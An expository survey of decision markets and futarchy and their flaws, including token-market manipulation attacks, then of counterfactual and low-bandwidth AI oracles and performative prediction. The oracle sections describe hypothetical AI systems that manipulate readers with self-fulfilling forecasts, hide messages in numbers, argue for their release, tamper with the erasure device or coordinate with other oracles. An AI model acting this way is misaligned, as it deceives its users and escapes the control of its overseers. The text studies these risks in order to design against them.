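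A decision scoring rule requires less than a complete utility function. The formula 2*mu* − *m*² uses a value of *u* only for the outcome that happens. A principal can request a forecast for every action, choose the action that looks best, and judge the result afterwards. To calculate *m*, the principal must still put an expected value on the chosen action's forecast. This can be much harder than judging one outcome, but anyone who chooses between uncertain actions must make some comparison of this kind, whatever scoring rule they use.

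An expert's uncertainty about the principal's values can discourage misreporting. If the expert thinks any valuation of the outcomes is possible, the principal might choose any action, and two distributions with the same average under one valuation have different averages under another. Misreporting any part of the forecast therefore risks a lower payment. This protection weakens as the expert learns what the principal likes.

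An expert can exploit errors in how a result is judged, even when the judging happens afterwards. Suppose project A is really worth 3 and the company's accounts will show 3, while project B is worth only 1 but will make the accounts show 5. An expert with shares that pay according to the accounts will recommend B and honestly report an expected value of 5. Even a perfect decision scoring rule has this problem, because it rewards the measured utility.

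A full forecast of B's consequences might reveal the problem before the company commits. But the expert has no strict incentive to describe those consequences accurately, since the payment can depend only on the expected value in the accounts. Boeken and colleagues' added score would provide an incentive if the actions were far enough apart in measured utility. The score would still cover only consequences the company later observes, and an expert who knew how to distort the accounts might be able to distort those observations too.

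## Whether conditional prices show the effect of a decision, 2015 to 2026

Under futarchy, Hanson's plan for government, voters choose a measure of national welfare through ordinary democratic politics. Speculators then bet on how that measure will turn out if the government adopts a proposed policy and if it does not. The government adopts the policy if the price conditional on adoption is higher, and traders get refunds on bets conditional on the option it rejects. Hanson's slogan is to vote on values but bet on beliefs. A 2014 introduction on the blog of Ethereum, a blockchain project, argued that futarchy would turn attention from personalities to proposals and let analysts profit from knowing more than the public.

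The traders in the earlier sections misreport because they profit from it. Futarchy has another fault, which would remain even if everyone traded honestly. The price of a conditional bet depends on how well things are likely to go given that the government takes an action, but the government needs to know what difference the action would make. The two differ whenever the decision would also reveal information about something else.

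An election in Maine shows how conditional prices can differ from the effect of a decision. In July 2026, after a scandal, the market probability that the Democrat Graham Platner would drop out rose from 9 to 96 per cent in a day, and the Democrats' chance of winning rose from 54 to 63 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) divides this 9-point gain by 0.87, the rise in the probability that he would drop out, and concludes that Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 points. This estimate assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only by pushing Platner out, and the post suggests that conditional markets would have given a cleaner estimate sooner. But if such a market had opened a week before the scandal, its traders would have known that candidates often drop out because of scandals, which can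 hurt the whole party. The price of "Democrats win if Platner drops out" might therefore have been low even if every trader thought a replacement would do better.

### Honest answers to the wrong question

Hanson listed the two faults separately in a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, as "decision selection bias" and "incentives to bias". In 2015 a blogger called Anders_H gave a detailed example of the first in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In his example, Americans are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and a market estimates the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack under each. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that the choice of president does not affect whether an attack happens.

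| Kim Jong-un | Election winner | Number of states | States with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Loses power | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Loses power | Bush | 2 | 0 |

An attack happens in two of the seven states, so the risk is 2/7 whoever becomes president. But Clinton wins in three states and Bush in four, with one attack in each group, so honest traders put the risk at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Voters who elected Bush because of these prices would be no safer. Statisticians call Kim's survival a confounder, because it is linked to both the election result and the attack.

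One reader objected that the difference disappears if voters learn before the election whether Kim is still in power. Traders would then put the risk under either candidate at 1/2 if he was and at zero if he was not. Anders_H replied that the problem affects people who trade before learning a fact that will influence both the decision and the outcome. A separate market for each combination of facts would help, but ten yes-or-no facts would require 1,024 markets per candidate.

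*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) applied the argument to a real market that used internet points. The market's prices implied an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4 per cent if it did not. Perhaps traders feared that NATO and Russian aircraft would clash. They may also have thought that only unusually aggressive leaders would declare a no-fly zone, and that such leaders would take other risks too. Betting on events well after the decision rules out reverse causation, but it does not rule out hidden causes such as the leaders' aggressiveness.

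In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld used Newcomb's problem to argue that futarchy follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news, rather than causal decision theory, which recommends the act with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. Taking both boxes cannot change what is in the closed box, but conditional prices would be near $1 million for taking only the closed box and near $1,000 for taking both. Dynomight later credited Demski's *Futarchy Fix* (2017) with essentially the same point about futarchy.

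Many philosophers would take one box, so this example alone does not show that futarchy chooses badly. The election example is stronger evidence that it does, because a voter who already knew Kim's fate would see no reason to prefer Bush under either theory.

### The trick coin

Anders_H thought an organisation would definitely solve the problem if it bound itself to follow the closing prices and reversed all trades on the rejected option. Only the prices could then influence the decision. In June 2025 Dynomight answered with an example about two coins.

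Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 per cent chance that this side is heads. A contract on either coin pays $1 if that coin lands heads. At the close, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds the contracts on the other. Twenty-four hours before the close, everyone will learn which side coin B always lands on.

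Consider a trader who buys a contract on B for 80 cents before that announcement.

- With probability 0.59, B turns out to be the heads coin. Its price rises to $1, the organiser flips it, and the trader gains 20 cents.
- With probability 0.41, B turns out to be the tails coin. Its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the trader gets the 80 cents back.

The trader cannot lose by buying B at any price below $1. Contracts on A count only if B is the tails coin, and then they pay out 60 per cent of the time, so A should trade at 60 cents. Anyone who compared the two prices before the announcement would choose the worse coin.

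Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon bid B up to 90 per cent. Another user tried to correct the gap between the coins by opening more markets, but failed. Dynomight had correctly predicted how people would trade, but by the close everyone knew what B was, and the prices indicated the right coin.

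Dynomight then changed the rules so that the fault could last until the decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 ends trading immediately, a 2 reveals what kind of coin B is, and any other number does nothing. The end of trading and the announcement are equally likely to come first. Suppose B's price, x, is higher than A's. If trading ends first, the organiser flips B, and the contract is worth 0.59 on average. If the announcement comes first, the contract is worth $1 with probability 0.59 and a refund of x with probability 0.41. The fair price is therefore

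x = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41x),

which gives x ≈ 0.74. A still trades at 0.60, so whenever trading ends before the announcement, the organiser flips the worse coin.

The organiser loses only one percentage point through the mistake here. But by the same calculation, B's price would stay above A's as long as B's chance of being the heads coin was more than 3/7, or about 43 per cent, so the organiser could lose as much as 17 points. This can happen even when no trader lies or tries to steer the decision, because each one pays what the contract is worth under the rules.

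### When the information arrives

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that may come out after traders set the prices but before someone makes the decision. To avoid this, he would allow trading by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and would announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand.

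If nobody knows when the decision will be made, Hanson would hold a new market just before each time it could be made, with waiting as one of the options. In the coin example, a contract that counts only if the organiser flips B now is worth $0.59, and the equivalent contract on A is worth $0.60. If the organiser is free to wait for the announcement, waiting is worth 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about $0.84, so the prices would correctly favour waiting.

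A decision maker's inside knowledge can distort conditional prices even when everyone knows when the decision will be made. The following example simplifies one about a chief executive that Hanson gives in *Decision Selection Bias* on Overcoming Bias. Suppose a company will be worth 105 if its board dismisses the chief executive, and either 130 or 70, with equal probability, if the board keeps the chief executive. Only the board knows which. Outsiders should favour dismissal, since 105 is more than the average of 130 and 70. But they know that the board will keep the chief executive only if the company will then be worth 130. The conditional prices are therefore 130 for keeping and 105 for dismissing, which would mislead any shareholder who relied on them.

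Hanson chose the example to show the worst case, and says that most of the other patterns tried produced no such reversal. Manifold's newsletter compares the coin example to gerrymandering, a real weakness of elected government that careful rules can reduce. It argues that the coin example requires exactly known odds, a scheduled revelation and a decision that depends on one market alone. The revelation is the most realistic of these conditions, because important news often arrives between a forecast and a decision.

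Scott Alexander proposed another way to deal with such news in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (January 2026). Suppose that economic growth would be three points higher under Democrats than under Republicans. Suppose also that there is a 25 per cent chance of an oil discovery, which would add five points under either party and raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. Conditional markets held today would give 5.31 per cent growth under the Democrats and 3.88 under the Republicans. The gap is 1.44 points instead of three because an oil discovery is more likely in the cases where Republicans win.

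Alexander would add markets on what those conditional prices will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil. The Democratic price will be 10 if there is oil and 5 if there is not, so today's forecast of it is 6.25. The Republican forecast is 3.25, so the gap is the correct three points. The method still fails if voters respond to something that prices do not yet reflect, such as voters' private knowledge that their own finances have improved.

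FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that it has no fully general solution either. For forecasts meant to guide decisions, it relies on four conditions: a specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Having the context and a decision soon makes it less likely that something the forecaster doesn't know will influence the decision.

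### Deciding at random once in a while

A random choice carries no information about the economy or the board's private opinion. In 2022, Dynomight had already suggested a way to use this fact. An organisation promises to roll a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, it refunds every bet and decides as it likes, using the prices as advice. On a 20, the bets stand and the organisation tosses a coin to choose the action. Because bets count only on a 20, traders have to estimate what happens after a coin toss, which is the effect the organisation wants to know.

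This scheme also removes the trader's motive to lie about one option to profit from another, because the organisation refunds the bets whenever it uses the prices. In the full-support markets of 2011, by contrast, the prices may affect the random draw, so the principal has to weight the payments.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT (evidential decision theory) Flaw* recommends a similar scheme in which the bets stand only 0.1 per cent of the time. Traders have little reason to research a question when they will probably get their money back, so the post suggests multiplying the rewards. A sponsor who would have spent $10,000 on attracting traders could instead offer $10 million, payable one time in a thousand, and an insurer might cover that promise for about $10,010. Readers objected that traders would still have to tie up their own money for long periods. One suggested running 1,000 markets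 together and announcing that exactly one would count, so a trader could use the same money in all of them.

Hanson prefers to avoid adopting policies at random, because a bad one may be very expensive. A post on Overcoming Bias instead suggests that an organisation randomly reject 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. A reader asked whether the bets would then have to count only after a random rejection, and they would if the aim is an unbiased price. If an organisation considers 100 proposals and would normally accept half, the 5 per cent rule leads it to reject 52.5 on average, but only 2.5 of those rejections are random. A price that covers all of them would still mostly reflect the ordinary ones. Random rejections also provide no evidence of what happens after an adoption, as Hanson acknowledges.

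### Can traders create the bias themselves?

Hanson's remedies address cases where the decision maker has information that the prices don't reflect. In January 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong argued that traders' beliefs about what a decision would indicate can create the same bias. For example, if someone proposed spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity, traders might expect the market to approve such a luxury mainly when the economy is strong.

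Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad, and the bull lowers it by 2 in either case. If approval has an 80 per cent chance in good times and a 20 per cent chance in bad, then expected welfare is

- 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 48 = 88 given approval, and
- 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 given rejection.

The market therefore favours the bull by 28 points, although everyone knows it is a waste. The market could also reject a useful stimulus package for the opposite reason, because approving it would signal a recession. The critic calls futarchy "parasitic" because traders profit by using the decision to bet on the economy, while the organisation pays for the bad policy.

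The calculation assumes a link between approval and good times. That link is hard to sustain at the close if the organisation follows only the closing prices, because anyone who can see which price is higher already knows the decision and learns nothing more about the economy from it. Accurate prices for the two options should then differ only by the cost of the bull. A wrong price could still survive on the option that nobody expects the organisation to choose, since any trade correcting it would be refunded. The argument therefore applies best to prices well before the close and to organisations that decide by an average of past prices.

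The critic also argues that random decisions would make influence cheap to buy. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bidders gets a $1 million contract 1 per cent of the time, and bets stand only in those cases. In the other cases, officials choose the bidder with the higher market price 80 per cent of the time. A bad contractor that kept its own price higher would win the contract this way about 79 per cent of the time. It would risk its trading money only in the 0.5 per cent of cases where the coin toss chose it, so it could stake up to $158 million on its inflated price and still break even on average. A trader who knew the contractor was bad would have to tie up a similar sum for the same 0.5 per cent chance of a profit.

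Defenders of the scheme reply that the larger subsidies would attract larger bets against the contractor. But the coin toss removes only the motive to distort prices for trading profits. Like Boutilier's weather forecaster with a relative in the hall business, the contractor has an interest in the decision itself, and changing how its bets settle will not remove that interest.

### Decision markets in use

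Interest in futarchy has grown mainly among blockchain organisations. In their industry conference talk *Designing Conditional Markets and Futarchy*, kas.eth and Hanson (2024) said that key design questions were still open, including how to align a project's founders with its investors. The blog Marginal Revolution wrote in July 2026 that the world was "still decades behind" Hanson's decision markets, even though ordinary prediction markets had become popular.

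There have been small trials elsewhere. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes using decision markets to choose research projects for the MARS programme. Research has no equivalent of a share price, so the organisers had to find other measures of success. On Manifold, traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles, who committed to each move before the market for that round opened. The traders played whichever move had the highest price and won the match 4–3. Random play would win such a match half the time, so the result is weak evidence about whether the prices helped.

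Blockchain organisations have something like a share price, because their members hold a token that anyone can trade. In "asset futarchy", one conditional market estimates what the token will be worth if a proposal passes, and another estimates what it will be worth if the proposal fails. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) considers an organisation that accepts any proposal whose "pass" price is at least 2 per cent above its "fail" price. The paper describes five ways someone could get paid through a proposal without adding matching value for the other holders.

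In one example of price manipulation, a proposer asks for $300,000 to do work that costs $180,000. If the proposer does not do the work, a token is worth $0.99 after approval, but the proposal needs a price of $1.02 to pass. The proposer can hold the price at $1.02 by buying every token that sceptics offer, at a loss of 3 cents each. If the sceptics sell 4 million tokens, the loss is $120,000, which is less than the cost of the work. If they sell 10 million, the loss would be $300,000, so the proposer does the work, which makes the tokens worth $1.02. The other holders therefore get the work they paid for only if sceptics sell enough tokens.

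Vague proposals discourage sceptics from betting against them. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a proposal with undisclosed details is bad. Selling a million tokens would earn $26,000 if the proposal is bad and lose $60,000 if it is good. On average the sceptic would lose $8,400, and so stays out of the market despite thinking that the proposal is probably bad.

Another attack exploits decision selection bias without any manipulation. A proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign before anyone knows whether it will include a joint promotion with a major exchange. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the promotion and $100,000 without it. The promotion has a 20 per cent chance, so the campaign would lose $280,000 on average. But traders expect the proposal to pass mainly if the promotion goes ahead, so they price the token highly. If the news always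 came before the decision, the organisation would approve the campaign only with the promotion and would come out ahead. However, the high price can lead to approval before anyone knows whether the promotion will happen.

Accurate estimates of cause and effect would not stop every attack. Suppose a firm that supplies liquidity for the token asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its liquidity if the organisation refuses. Paying would reduce the token's value from $1.00 to $0.99, but with the threat in place, refusing would reduce it to $0.965. The proposal to pay passes because paying is better than refusing once the firm has made the threat. The organisation would do better with a reputation for never paying, but it cannot build one under a rule that compares one pair of prices at a time.

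The post concludes that asset futarchy needs people to screen out vague or threatening proposals before trading starts. Those reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block other people's, so the organisation would again depend on trust.

A reader familiar with Kleros, a blockchain organisation, thought the danger was more theoretical than practical. Someone had asked its cooperative for a job at above-market pay while it was cutting costs. Hiring the applicant might cost 1 or 2 per cent of the token's value, but the reader would have sold at a discount of 5 to 10 per cent if the request passed, because approval would mean the organisation had started hiring for political reasons. Discounts that large would make such proposals much harder to pass. The reply was that approval might only reveal an existing weakness. In that case the extra discount would be decision selection bias,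 though here it would protect the organisation from a bad proposal.

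## Oracles scored only when nobody reads the answer, from 2017

Under Dynomight's scheme with the 20-sided die, bets count only when the organisation ignores the prices. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had proposed a similar idea for AI in 2017. They wanted an oracle that would be safe even if it were very capable and cared only about its reward. One of their two designs earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads, and the other must choose its answer from a short list.

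### Why accuracy can be a dangerous goal

An oracle can't trade shares or run a company, but its readers can. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it may get more reward by giving answers that lead readers to make them true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a share price for people who trade on its forecasts. If it forecasts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. They would all prefer a rise, but anyone who expects a fall is still better off selling.

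In the bank-run example, an expert paid according to the quadratic score did best by announcing that a run was certain. A more capable system could search far more answers for one that makes the future easy to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that such futures are not generally good, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People would refuse to act on a forecast if doing so would obviously lead to catastrophe, but this only restricts the system to futures that look good to its readers.

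Armstrong imagines the owner of a small company asking an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the answer is 100 times the usual profit, the owner looks for a gamble that could pay that much and stakes everything on it. A third possible answer is £192,116,518,914.20. Its digits spell SUPERINT when split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and read as positions in the alphabet. The owner takes the hint and builds a superintelligence, which earns exactly that profit. The AI could give this answer without malice, because it needs only the ability to work out which answers would come true.

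An oracle might also gain by persuading a reader to release it from its isolated computer, because it could then take control of its own reward.

### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rorke's first design, the counterfactual oracle, works as follows.

1. A user asks a question, and the oracle's answer goes into sealed storage.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure might be 1 per cent.
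3. After an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automated scorer waits for the outcome, compares the two and gives the oracle its reward.
4. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero, its episode ends, and the user reads the answer.

The reward is therefore

I × S(p, i),

where S(p, i) is an ordinary score, as before, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the chance of erasure and q₀ the probability of the event when nobody reads an answer. The expected reward is

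ε × S(p, q₀).

This expression does not depend on what readers do. If they see a persuasive message, the oracle gets zero whatever they do next, and if the device erases the message, it persuades nobody. The factor ε reduces every answer's expected reward in the same proportion, so under a strictly proper score the best answer is still q₀.

The table shows the expected quadratic loss for several answers under the earlier reaction function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The last column shows the average loss after an erasure, when nobody reads the answer and we assume the event has a probability of 0.2 whatever the answer was.

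| Answer | True probability once people read it | Expected loss if people read it and it counts | Expected loss after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.208 | 0.160 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.222 | 0.178 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.800 |

As before, an ordinary oracle scores best by answering zero. A counterfactual oracle scores best by answering 0.2, which is the true probability if nobody reads the answer. But once people read it, the true probability is 0.28.

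*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the argument as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer and respond to it in the actual copy, but they never see it in the counterfactual copy, which alone determines the reward. Because the answer can't affect the reward through its readers, the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

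The argument assumes that the oracle cares only about the current episode. Otherwise it might use one answer to get an easier question next time. The argument also assumes that the oracle cannot influence the random device. In the example, an erased answer has an expected score of −0.16 at best, while an answer that people read scores zero. An oracle that could tamper with the device would therefore prevent erasures. Adding 1 to every score after an erasure would make the oracle favour erasures instead.

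### Erasure and random decisions compared

Erasure resembles the random decision rules of 2011. In both cases the principal makes a random draw, sees only one of the possible futures, and uses what happens in that future to give the forecaster an incentive to report honestly.

| | Random decision rule with full support | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| What the draw decides | Which action the principal takes | Whether anyone reads the answer |
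| What the forecaster reports | A forecast for every action | One forecast, for the world without the answer |
| Which branches can earn a score | All of them | Only the unread one |
| Adjustment to the score | Division by the probability of the action taken | None needed |
| What must have some chance of happening | Every action | Erasure |
| Price of the randomness | Sometimes taking a worse action | Sometimes losing the answer |

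Could a principal treat "read" and "erase" as two actions and score both? The oracle would give one forecast for each, and the principal would score the relevant one and divide by the probability of that branch. The expected total would be

S(r, f(r)) + S(u, q₀),

where r is the forecast for the branch in which people read r, and u is the forecast for the unread branch. The second term rewards honesty. The first is the original problem again, because r still affects the outcome after the draw. In the example, the oracle would truthfully report 0.2 for the unread branch and falsely report zero for the other.

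Dividing a forecast's score by the probability of the chosen action works in a decision market because the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of action. It can't remove an influence that continues after the choice. Scoring an oracle only when its answer is erased unread avoids this problem, but it can't elicit a forecast of what will happen once people have read the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that most earlier work on oracles tried to remove the influence of predictions in this way, and did not ask whether an oracle would have an incentive to report a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is still accurate after people respond to it.

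A principal can combine erasure with random choice. In the 2019 post *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. In one example, a donor has a million AI safety projects to choose from. The donor promises that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. The donor then asks which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. Erasure stops the answer from influencing the comparison, and the random choice gives every team some chance of being tested. But the team the oracle names has only about a two-in-a-million chance of being picked. An oracle that could calculate its expected reward would still have a reason to give its best answer, but one that had to learn from results would get almost no feedback.

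### A short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People read all its answers, and its reward depends on what happens next, so it can still make self-fulfilling predictions. Its safety comes from choosing its answers from a short list. A choice from 1,000 options carries about 10 bits of information, compared with about 47 for a 14-digit profit forecast. This leaves little room for a hidden message, and users can check every option beforehand.

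The donor could ask this oracle which team to fund, choose a second team at random, and reward the oracle if its pick did better than the random one over the year. The answer now affects which team gets the money, but the oracle cannot add an argument for its own release.

Several short answers can together carry as much information as a long one. Five choices from 1,000 options carry about 50 bits, enough for the SUPERINT forecast. If two oracles each supply part of a dangerous message, neither part might look suspicious. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that people can split into small parts, verifying each answer before asking for the next.

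Armstrong later compared the designs in a simulation. On each turn, an oracle announces a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depends on the announcement plus random noise. Announcements of −2 and 4 are correct on average. An announcement of 2.5 represents hacking the system or tricking the user, and its loss is always zero.

- An oracle that took no account of its own influence, and simply announced the average of past outcomes, settled on 4 in 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs. The noise there is so large that the expected loss is 16. In the other runs it got stuck at −5, with a loss of 9.
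- An oracle that could try 101 different numbers found the hack at 2.5 and kept using it.
- A low-bandwidth oracle that could announce only whole numbers never found the hack. It chose −2 in about half the runs and −3 in the others, because both have an expected loss of 1.
- A counterfactual oracle with a 10 per cent chance of erasure settled on 1, the average outcome after an erasure.

The short list prevented the hack but did not guarantee honesty, since announcing −3 led to an average outcome of −4. The counterfactual oracle's answer was accurate only for turns when the answer was erased. When people received the answer 1, the average outcome was 2.

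### Erasure as a way of training

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) explains the design as a form of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labeled with the right answers. An erasure amounts to choosing the current question as a training example. Nobody sees the system's answer, the actual outcome becomes the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the system to reduce the difference between the answer and the label. When people do read the answer, the system learns nothing from the result.

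A developer could instead train the system only once, on old data, but patterns in that data may not last as the world changes. Paul Christiano had already suggested a remedy in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which is to keep labelling a random sample of the questions the system meets in use, chosen only after it has answered. If the system cannot predict which questions will be chosen, it cannot behave well on those and badly on the rest. This guarantee does not cover what happens after people read the answers. In the running example, the system would still be trained to answer 0.2, while users would face a probability of 0.28.

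Armstrong and O'Rorke's formula gives a reward of zero to answers that people read. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, a learning algorithm that counted those zeros as feedback would receive 99 uninformative rewards for every useful one. Skipping the update whenever someone reads the answer avoids this.

Armstrong also found a version for systems that have no reward and only predict the next item in a sequence. The operators add a special marker to the record whenever they erase a prediction. From then on they always add the marker before asking for a prediction, so the system predicts what usually follows an erasure. They can also compare its predictions with and without the marker to estimate how much its answers influence events. In the running example, a predictor that allowed for its own influence and gave a self-consistent answer would predict 1/3 without the marker and 0.2 with it.

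Alex Turner objected to Dai's account because the scorer is a physical machine, which a clever enough system might tamper with. Making the scorer hard to hack would still leave developers running a system that was "looking for ways to hurt you". Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, would not optimise for such tampering, and that the danger lay in goals a system might acquire during training anyway. Dai concluded that safety would require a rather unnatural kind of system, one that minimises its error while acting as if it did not influence the label, even when it does. Erasure specifies what to reward but does not guarantee that training would produce such a system.

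### When losing an answer costs too much

People will be less willing to throw away the answer to a more important question. A health ministry that asks about a coming epidemic will want to read the forecast every time. It also can't simply ask again after an erasure, because if it plans to do so, the first answer will describe a world in which the ministry reads the second answer.

One reader suggested that the oracle assume all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that this would make every answer depend on a very unlikely world. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, three erasures in a row happen once in a million attempts, and the user in that world would probably be frustrated enough to behave strangely.

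Making erasures rarer saves more answers, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a problem this creates when people ask a predictor to imagine an erasure. Suppose the chance of a genuine erasure is one in a million, and the predictor puts the chance that a hostile AI has rigged the random device to erase the answer at one in 100,000. If an erasure happens, rigging is then about ten times as likely as luck, so the predictor would mostly be describing a world in which a hostile AI is already at work. With a genuine erasure rate of 1 per cent, the predictor would attribute only one erasure in 1,000 to rigging. People in the imagined world might also notice how unlikely the erasure was, decide that they were living in a simulation and change their behaviour.

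*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a way to avoid losing any answers. The erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle plans with. The oracle calculates what would happen if nobody read its answer, and people then read it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar proposal for "Scientist AI", a planned system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Users would ask it for the probability of an event, assuming that its output was deleted at once.

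Both proposals avoid erasing the answer, but without a real erasure, no outcome from the unread world can reveal errors in the oracle's model of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that if the imagined situation contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid.

### Several oracles at once

A reader of Dai's post pointed out that erasing one oracle's answer does not erase the others'. Suppose two firms run separate counterfactual oracles on the same event. Each has an independent 1 per cent chance of erasure, and people react in the same way whether they see one forecast or two identical ones. After the first firm erases an answer, there is still a 99 per cent chance that people read the second firm's forecast, p. The event's probability is then

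0.99 × (0.2 + 0.4p) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.396p.

This answer is best for the first oracle and, by the same reasoning, for the second. Both therefore answer about 0.331, which is close to 1/3, the fixed point that erasure was meant to avoid. Neither oracle has any incentive to influence its readers, but each learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. In the bank run example, such a pair could settle on the panic forecast.

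If the firms used the same random draw, they would erase both answers together, and both oracles would again answer 0.2. Rival firms might not agree to this, or even know about each other's oracles.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a worse possibility, that two similar systems may each reason that the other will give the same answer. Each system is then in effect choosing for both, so the incentive to manipulate returns. In the example, the best shared answer is about 0.01, although the event would have a probability of about 0.20. The paper is therefore pessimistic about asking a predictor to ignore only its own output. It puts somewhat more hope in asking about worlds without powerful AI, for instance by asking only about the past.

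### Messages from the erased world

An entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed a way to get much more from a counterfactual oracle. The user promises that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will spend a week watching events and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle tries to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters.

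The entrant also recognized that a hostile AI that took over during that week could write the message itself. An accurate oracle would then show the hostile AI's words to people in a world where that AI did not yet exist, and those words might persuade them to build it. The oracle would have no harmful motive, because it would only be predicting the message. Low-bandwidth oracles have a milder form of the problem. Suppose a hostile AI is about to seize control of the oracle's reward and set it to the maximum, and one option on the list would stop that AI. The oracle then gets a higher reward by recommending a different option.

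A series of oracles could carry such a message further back. A hostile AI that appeared in week 10 could reach people in week 9 through a one-week oracle, take over then, and use another oracle to reach week 8. The contest's participants found that they could break the chain by not using one-week oracles for a week after any erasure. The week that the oracle predicts then contains no other oracle's answers, so a message can travel back only one step. Insurance could compensate clients left without answers.

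This does not rule out a hostile AI that arises on its own within the week. One participant replied that such an AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain influence in a world where the erasure never happened, and might not think that worthwhile. Using oracles only for short-range forecasts reduces the risk further but means giving up long-range ones.

### A world the reader was never in

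Heitzig objects to the question that a counterfactual oracle answers. Someone who asks what will happen "assuming I never learn this answer" makes the assumption false by reading the reply. They knew beforehand that they would read it, so the reply describes a situation they were never in. In the running example, the forecast they receive is eight percentage points too low.

For some questions, a forecast can be useful even if reading it makes it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating prophecies. In the epidemic example, many infections are certain if nobody reads a forecast, so a counterfactual oracle would forecast them with certainty. The government would then impose distancing and prevent them. The forecast would be wrong, but the government would have learned what would happen without distancing.

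The objection also doesn't apply to work that is valuable whether or not a prediction comes true. In the contest, Dai suggested asking an oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum over some period if nobody saw its answer. If the answer was erased, the researchers would write their posts as usual, and an automated system would measure how closely the predictions matched them. If it wasn't erased, people could read the ideas early, and a good argument would be just as useful even if its predicted author never wrote it.

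Heitzig's objection is strongest for someone like the start-up founder, who wants to know her chances now that she and her investors have read the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that a second copy of the AI check whether releasing the first copy's answer could cause harm, without changing that answer. The second copy could work out that releasing the founder's forecast of 0.2 would raise the probability to 0.28. But publishing 0.28 as a correction would raise the probability again, and further corrections would keep raising it towards 1/3. Heitzig prefers to ask directly what will happen once someone has read the answer, which means handling questions that have several self-consistent answers.

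## Scoring a single forecast that moves its own outcome, 2020 to 2025

Erasure works only if someone can discard the answer. A bank cannot discard its estimate of a borrower's risk, because it uses that estimate to set the interest rate. If it expects a default, it charges more, and the higher payments make a default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) open *Performative Prediction* with this example. The paper brought the problem into machine learning and proposed two standards for judging a prediction that people will act on.

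D(θ) denotes the data that results when people act on the predictions of a model θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), so changing the model changes both its predictions and the data it has to predict.

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.
- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on D(θ), the data that this model has produced. A bank that retrained a stable model on its latest loans would get the same model back.

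In one case of an example in the paper, the true probability of an event is f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p after a model predicts p. Under the quadratic loss, the stable prediction is 75 per cent, which equals the event's true probability once that prediction is made. The optimal prediction is 83.3 per cent, although the event then happens only 76.7 per cent of the time, because its expected loss is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable prediction.

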